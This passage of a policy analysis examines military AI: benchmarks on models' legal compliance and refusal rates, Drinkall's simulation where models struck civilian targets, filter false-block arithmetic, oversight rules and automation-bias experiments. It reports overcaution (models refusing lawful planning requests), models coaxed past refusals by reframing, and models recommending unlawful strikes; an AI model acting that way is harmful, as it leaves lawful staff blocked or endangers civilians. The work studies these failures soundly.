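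A more recent test suggests that models are much less strict about targeting. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found that about half of the commercial models it tested identified military targets when first asked, and almost all did so after a simple change in how the request was presented (Terrill, November 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*).

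Whether those answers were errors depends on who was asking. An intelligence analyst with the right orders may ask for targets and a stranger using a public chatbot may not, but the model receives much the same words from both. A model that judges only the wording will either block the analyst or help the stranger. Access rules can separate the two, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to trained refusals. It is more worrying that a new framing changed the result so easily, because it would also work for somebody inside the network who had permission to log in but not to make such requests.

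### Lawful questions with unlawful answers

A planner can ask a proper question and receive a recommendation that would break the law, which a filter that checks only requests cannot detect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure in *WARBENCH*, using 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In January and February 2026, they asked nine models for a course of action in each scenario. Military law experts wrote checklists for the legal constraints, and a panel of three models applied them to the answers.

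| Model | Refused (%) | Legally compliant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7 | 38.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 | 31.0 |

Refusal rates and legal compliance rise together across all nine models, with a correlation of about 0.7, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusals are "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. The correlation is mainly due to three small models that score low on both. Among the strongest models, though, the refusal rate is a poor guide to how lawful a model's advice is. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and when it did answer, it complied with the law slightly less.

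The pattern of refusals also suggests that the models reacted more to subject matter than to law. The three commercial models at the top of the table refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any of the 13 set in post-Soviet Eurasia, which were just as violent. Since Li's team had replaced the country names, the models presumably recognised the conflict from other details. If this happened on a military network, staff working on the Middle East would face many more false blocks than colleagues working on Ukraine.

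Most of the unlawful recommendations seem to have come from failing to notice a legal constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 90.4% of the constraints that applied, while Llama-3.2-3B identified only 25.4%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. These are also the models that can run on a laptop in the field, and compressing them to run faster lowered their compliance, which fell from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

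The top scores in the table call for some caution because the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, graded their own answers as well as those of the other models.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, and cites the study by Mavi and colleagues as an example of testing for such refusals. He simulated a crisis in which six imaginary nations, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions each over 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. He never prompted the models to commit a war crime. He ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1.

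Gemini-2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The strikes also grew more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate the expected civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use site, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

GPT-4o had refused 98.8% of Mavi's unlawful prompts, but in Drinkall's simulation it committed a breach in one run out of three. The rate per decision was much lower. Each run allows up to 252 choices, and GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per run, or about 0.6% of the maximum. The simulation shows how a rate that looks negligible on a single question becomes a serious risk when a system makes hundreds of choices in a row. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression,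 and he had no human players for comparison. The results are therefore better evidence of differences between models than of what any of them would do in a real headquarters.

### From public models to military networks

None of these experiments took place on a military network, and how well the results apply to one depends on the supplier. Albergotti reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (February 2026) that OpenAI would give the GenAI.mil portal the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, whereas Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. FitzGerald's results for public models are therefore probably a better guide to the portal's version of ChatGPT than to its versions of Gemini and Grok. The results may also be out of date, because ChatGPT only reached the portal at the end of August, and the newest models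 with detailed results here are the ones Li's team tested at the start of the year.

The larger gap is between a model answering one question and a staff working through a targeting list. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, argue that tests should cover the whole system, including the data, the screens, the people, the chain of command and the pace of work. They point out that AI companies' safety tests, which determine whether a model is fit to sell, leave out the law of war and military decision support.

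The Pentagon told Congress that AI tools had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time does not show the tools were accurate. A useful test would also count how often the tools wrongly marked a place as clear of civilians.

Tests that stop after one attempt don't account for users rewording a question after a refusal. They may exaggerate how much work a false block prevents, because a soldier can rephrase a legitimate question. They will also make the gate look stronger than it is, because someone seeking a prohibited answer can rephrase too.

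### What the error rates mean for a million requests

When prohibited requests are rare, even a fairly accurate gate will block more lawful requests than prohibited ones. A hypothetical network handles 1,000,000 requests, of which one in 1,000 is prohibited. Its gate catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. Both rates are plausible. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 95% of Mavi's unlawful prompts, and GPT-5 Mini refused about 1% of requests in the mixed workload described earlier.

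There are 1,000 prohibited requests, and the gate stops 950 of them and misses 50. It also stops 1% of the 999,000 lawful requests, which is 9,990. That makes 10,940 blocks in all, of which only 8.7% are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are prohibited, *c* the share of those that the gate catches and *f* the share of lawful requests that it blocks, then

correct share of blocks = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

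Because *p* is so small here, the result depends heavily on *f*. A reviewer would find that the blocked requests included more than ten lawful ones for every prohibited one.

Suppose users complain and the operator cuts the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1%. A better filter might do this and still catch 95% of prohibited requests. Loosening the existing filter would probably let more of them through, so the last row uses an assumed catch rate of 80%.

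| Gate | Lawful requests blocked | Prohibited requests stopped | Prohibited requests missed | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 9,990 | 950 | 50 | 8.7% |
| Better filter | 999 | 950 | 50 | 48.7% |
| Original filter, loosened | 999 | 800 | 200 | 44.5% |

The last two rows look almost the same to anyone who studies only the blocks. Both have 8,991 fewer false blocks, and in both nearly half of the blocks are correct. But the loosened filter also permits 150 more prohibited requests than before. That is one extra false permit for about every 60 false blocks avoided, so loosening the filter makes sense only if a false permit does less harm than 60 false blocks. That may well be true for a system that drafts travel orders, but it would be much harder to defend for one that helps to choose targets.

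## What human oversight do the rules require?

Most government rules on human oversight are meant for weapons that choose their own targets, so they give little help to a headquarters deciding how strict to make a filter. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and does not specify how closely a person must be involved. British and NATO rules cover many more uses of AI, but in more general terms. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the latest UN talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep working for two more years.

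### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, replacing a 2012 version), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank potential targets itself, but it engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

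This is not a requirement for a human in the loop. The directive does not define "appropriate", and a person can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. A ship's officer who switches on a defensive gun has judged that it should shoot down whatever flies fast at the ship from a certain direction, and doesn't have to approve each burst. The US government explained its position in a 2018 paper for the UN talks: human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, and the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. (OpenAI's promise about autonomous weapons, which applies where policy "requires human control", may therefore cover less than it seems to.)

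Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported.

The directive attaches conditions to the standard. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that this duty carried over from the earlier version.

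Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on what it does and what it attacks:

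| Kind of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attack by firing at objects | Exempt |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by firing at objects | Exempt |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic means such as jamming against objects | Exempt |
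| Any other autonomous weapon, including any that selects people as targets | Required |

"Supervised" here means that an operator, or human on the loop, can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemptions therefore favour supervised weapons that fire at missiles or drones. An unsupervised weapon that targets people would need the three signatures but could lawfully receive them. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

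### A revision that is overdue

The 2023 text of the directive still applies, although it was due to be updated in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a new review every year. The department had issued nothing by the end of September, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Russian outlet RTVI summarised in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), and it does not appear to have published a new version since.

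The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which a drafter could use to justify tightening or loosening the directive. The military's new targeting doctrine offers more clues. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision approved in April without public announcement. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, but also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

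A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well describe what US forces do today, but the directive requires less than that, so the department could stop doing it without breaking its own rule. If the department revises the directive, the senior review probably matters more than the wording of the standard, because an undefined word like "appropriate" constrains people mainly when a named official has to sign that a particular weapon meets it.

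The department's principles for responsible AI have even less force. The department set out six tenets in a 2021 memo, among them real-time monitoring of AI systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo and not a department instruction. The office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts. The review surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, since the department has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

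### The Senate's attempt to spell out "appropriate"

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the directive's standard into law and to explain what it requires in practice. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the features that systems would need:

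- Human operators must be able to supervise the system.
- They must have a way to intervene or to terminate what it is doing.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- The people in control must receive adequate monitoring data.

The draft would also require record-keeping, create a repository of failures and near misses, and give the department's existing weapons reviews a legal basis. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as expected against an adaptive enemy, although the department had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

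An inspector could check most of this list, such as whether a drone has a working command that calls off an attack. It is harder to check whether human judgment over the drone is "appropriate", because two honest officials might never agree. The draft still largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does not require a person's approval before each strike.

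The committee did set one absolute limit, which would bar the military from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Biden administration's 2024 guidance on AI in national security had forbidden agencies to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but NSPM-11 rescinded both that guidance and the memorandum behind it. The Senate's ban would be harder to remove, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But it would be narrower in one respect, because it covers the decision to launch and not the analysis that leads up to it. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

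None of these duties is law yet. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, as reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and eight days later the House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That programme overlaps with the Senate's repository, so incident reporting may have the best chance of surviving negotiations.

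In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", which ties the oversight duties to a much larger dispute about money and Iran. The bill's contents were still unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts in Congress about a new command for autonomous warfare. There is no final text yet, so the Senate's duties could still be kept or dropped. If this Congress ends in January without passing a joint bill, the next will have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

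### Britain, NATO and the 2023 declaration

The UK's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has a much wider scope than Directive 3000.09, covering AI throughout British defence, from weapons to office software. The Ministry of Defence published this internal directive in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The responsibility principle requires people to establish who is responsible for an AI system and to define how humans will control it throughout its life. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI to see that this happens.

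For weapons, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. The British rules differ more in scope, because JSP 936 also covers AI planning assistants that have no connection to weapons. However, JSP 936 is internal ministry policy that binds the ministry's staff, not a law passed by Parliament.

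NATO's six principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, cover AI applications generally. They call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and "appropriate human-machine interaction". Users must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to turn them into rules for its own forces.

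The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is also non-binding. It is unusually explicit that military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An early version also called for human control over actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted this.

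American support for such declarations has since weakened. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must therefore still comply with the Act for its civilian sales. But the Act does not apply when armed forces use the system for defence.

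### Two more years of UN talks

The only negotiations that might produce a binding treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A group of government experts spent three years preparing the elements of a new instrument. The draft combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the role of humans in the use of force. Bonnie Docherty welcomed this structure at the group's last session (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The section on human judgment and control was one of the disputed passages. Diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to support its position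 on the text. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, and the group approved a non-binding final version by consensus early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

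The Washington Post reported, according to RTVI, that on the last day American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that these weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Three people familiar with the closed discussions described the changes, and neither government replied to the newspaper's questions. If the account is right, the United States opposed a check that its own Directive 3000.09 does not require for autonomous weapons.

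The experts' text then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

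Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument. Both reactions are fair, but the objectors will have the same veto in 2028. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, which votes by majority, but the main military powers might never join the resulting treaty.

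Existing law applies in the meantime. Under the law of war, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A commander has the same duties when advice comes from a language model as when it comes from a staff officer.

### "Appropriate" or "meaningful"?

States that want a treaty generally ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment".

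The case for an "appropriate" standard is that weapons and settings vary widely. If a ship has seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the crew defenceless. But letting a munition that circles over a town for hours looking for a certain type of truck strike without approval would be reckless. A flexible standard can treat these cases differently and adjust as the technology improves.

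Critics usually complain that nobody can show a breach of this standard. The directive sets no minimum, so a government can declare almost any level of involvement appropriate, and outsiders cannot check. The munition over the town illustrates the concern. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

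"Control" suggests a continuing ability to affect what the weapon does, which "judgment" does not, and "meaningful" sounds stricter than "appropriate". But the phrase "meaningful control" does not by itself specify whether the munition may search for ten minutes or six hours, or over one square kilometre or 100, so a government could call its control meaningful about as easily as the Pentagon calls its judgment appropriate.

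The Red Cross has a more useful proposal, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would restrict the rest through limits on, for example, the type of target, the duration and area of the attack, and the presence of civilians. An investigator could establish from the facts that such limits had been breached. A single fixed limit may not suit every setting, because an area that is dangerously large in a city may be harmless in the open ocean, but a treaty could set different limits for each. Directive 3000.09 already calls for limits on time and area, but it ties them to the commander's intentions, which outsiders cannot see.

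The parties also disagree about which systems the standard should apply to. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, and that the word "lethality" was in dispute in Geneva. If the rules covered only lethal weapons, a state could argue that they didn't apply to a weapon built to destroy radars, even though radars often have crews.

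In the United States, the dispute is more about software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Under the directive's current definitions, a program that suggests targets to an operator can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review as long as the operator makes the selection. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

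The CSIS proposal is more convincing on one point, because an operator who accepts nearly every suggestion has selected the targets only in a formal sense. But a definition broad enough to cover all targeting software might also cover databases and mapping tools, and three senior officials could hardly review them all carefully. A narrower rule might require this review only for software whose suggestions operators would have little time to check.

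### Do the rules cover refusals and advice?

The rules are easier to apply to a missile than to software that doesn't fire anything, such as a language model that compares two ways of striking a bridge or a filter that blocks the comparison. The table shows how far each rule covers these cases. It includes a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, which deals with refusals by people rather than by software.

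| Rule | Does it cover a model that only advises? | Does it deal with a wrongful block? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | No |
| Senate draft | Depends on the final definition of covered systems | Possibly, as an incident to report |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Indirectly, through its principle of reliability |
| NATO principles | Yes | Indirectly, through reliability |
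| Political Declaration | Yes, explicitly | No |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes, if a supplier can cause it |
| Counter-drone memo | No | Yes, if an official denies the request |

Directive 3000.09 aims to prevent "unintended engagements". The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. These are false permits, in which force is allowed that should have been blocked. The directive gives one firm instruction about an automated gate. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact with its operator, it must not select and engage new targets by itself, so the gate has to block new engagements even if that results in a false block.

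The directive doesn't fit either version of the bridge case well. Version A involves no weapon. In version B, if the commander used a homing missile and it hit the target he had selected, the missile would have met the directive's requirements even though civilians died. His legal duty to take feasible precautions would still apply, and it protects the people in the clinic more than the directive does.

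NSPM-11 addresses blocks much more directly. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". On a strict reading, the approval condition applies only to modifications, so OpenAI's safety stack would be a problem merely because it can block a mission request. On a looser reading, the condition applies to all of these actions, and a filter that the government had approved would be acceptable. The looser reading seems more sensible, since any working filter prevents some use of the system. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so a cautious supplier might prefer to give the government control of the filter.

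The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. This requirement applies to a model that only advises, and an agency could reasonably read "corrective action" to include releasing a request that a filter has wrongly blocked. The memorandum does not require that anyone have the power to release blocked requests, or that anyone review what the filter lets through.

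The department has a fairly exact rule for refusals by human officials. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The official must send the denial to the joint task force on counter-drone work. Every obstacle to approval needs an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If no answer comes within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The policy does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone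 guidance*).

Much of that procedure would suit automated gates if the deadline were much shorter. The planner in version A would at least know who owned the filter and where to appeal. But the memo requires an explanation only for refusals, and it directs approvers to count delay as a risk. If copied unchanged, the procedure would encourage a filter's owner to reduce false blocks but give them no comparable reason to look for false permits.

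Under Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a model rewrote the program that compares targets with the no-strike list, the rules would very likely require a person to approve the new code, but no equivalent rule requires a person to check the clinic's location before the program clears a strike.

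## What must a human reviewer be able to do for oversight to work?

A rule can require human review without giving the reviewer any real chance of changing the outcome. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms with research on how people work with computers in 2022, and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. Those policies were not written for armed forces, but an officer who reviews what a military filter has blocked can face the same difficulty.

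To change the outcome, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine under review, enough time, the competence to judge, the authority to refuse, a working way to stop the action, and no penalty for using it. An inspector can test for each of these.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Plant cases in which the machine's data are wrong, and see whether the reviewer can find out | Every screen the reviewer can open draws on the same database |
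| Time | Measure how long a sound check takes, and compare that with the time reviewers spend | Hard cases take the same few seconds as easy ones |
| Competence | Ask the reviewer what an approval will affect and where the evidence for it is, before showing the answer | Reviewers cannot explain approvals they have given |
| Authority to refuse | In an exercise, have a junior reviewer refuse a senior officer's request | Somebody else routinely reverses the refusals |
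| A working stop | Refuse a test request and check that it cannot proceed by another route, then repeat with parts of the system switched off | The log shows a refusal, but the action went ahead |
| No penalty | Compare the appraisals of reviewers who often refuse with those of reviewers who rarely do | Only refusals require a written explanation |

Several of these tests adapt tests Jarmak designed for software teams. They build on a framework by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer must be able to stop or change the action, obtain the evidence, decide freely and be prepared for the job. The framework is theoretical, so passing every test would not guarantee good decisions. A failed test is more informative, because a single missing condition can defeat a review.

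In version B of the bridge case, the commander had the rank and the means to stop the strike but no independent information. The model's comparison and the no-strike check both used the clinic's old location, so the check seemed to confirm the comparison. A recent satellite image might have exposed the error.

An inspector should check that the system actually stops for the reviewer, rather than assume it does. Jarmak found that her own approval queue did not reliably stop anything, because scripts could skip the wait for a person when components were missing. Another of her safeguards stopped working when a required program was absent, and like the queue it failed open, letting actions proceed unchecked. An inspector should also check what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time, since a request that proceeds by default after ten minutes doesn't need anyone's approval.

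Penalties for refusing are harder to detect because they seldom appear in a written rule. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes the problem more to institutions than to software. It argues that doctrine, command climate and the way officers are evaluated determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or an obstacle. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo makes refusing more work than approving because it requires a signed explanation only for denials.

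In 2026, Wei and Shu proposed building some of these conditions into the system itself. Authorised staff could reject or override an output without breaking the workflow, and could see which model, version, data and rules produced it. Doubtful or high-consequence cases would go automatically to a higher level of review, and no output could trigger force by itself. The planner in version A could then find out which rule had blocked the request and ask someone to override it. These four properties would help the people in version B less, because a more senior officer would have seen the same wrong location and none of the properties guarantees the reviewer enough time.

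### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

A reviewer who has everything listed in the table may still accept whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists have also documented the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment. Experiments on military tasks have found both errors.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those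 with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more willing to rely on AI without making them much better at judging it. But some of the changes corrected mistakes, so the percentages measure reliance, not error.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a lab and 423 online, none of them recruited as military personnel. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

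When the robot disagreed, people reversed themselves in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online, although the robot had said that it could be wrong. In these cases, accuracy fell from 72.1% for their first answers to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Over the whole mission, accuracy fell about half as much, because the robot agreed in the other half of the trials and people then nearly always kept their answers. Participants could not look at the marked image again, so the robot's opinion was their only further evidence.

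Military participants have shown less deference to AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference.

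Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison shows which source people trusted more, but not whether they would have caught a wrong target. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny.

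*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which trainee officers watched short films of a person approaching a friendly soldier and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried a correct AI label for what the person was holding, some a wrong label and some none. The labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees who saw clear footage or to another 27 who saw blurred footage, though a modest effect could go undetected in a group of 27.

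The trainees also ignored labels that could have helped them. In the clear footage, replacing a rifle with an unusually shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94% to 32%, and a correct label did not significantly improve the odds. These trainees were not deferring to the machine, but they were still likely to make the wrong decision about the person holding the camera.

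In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed and civilians in 9.0%, but these trials include ones in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the rates estimated with the statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

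Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as civilians. That figure is probably much too high. They counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched to it, and they analysed 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easier trials in which cadets would have received AI advice. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

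Military training may explain why the cadets and the Israeli personnel resisted the machine better than Holbrook's volunteers. Another possible explanation is that the tasks differed. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, and the Australian trainees could see the weapon, while Holbrook's volunteers had nothing left to check. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, but the second fits the first condition in the table and would be easier for an army to act on.

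The military results also exclude errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. These errors matter most for false permits, but Kahn and colleagues note that they could not test them. Earlier research they cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A gate that has been right for months could therefore make its reviewers less alert than a 12-minute survey would suggest.

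### The Patriot shootdowns and Lavender

In 2003, US Patriot air-defence units shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures. Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both contributed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. A crew may have full authority to hold fire but little reason to do so if the equipment that misidentified an aircraft also supplies most of what the crew knows about it.

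In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes made the opposite error and shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading. Training crews only to distrust the machine might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would have made an error like this one more likely.

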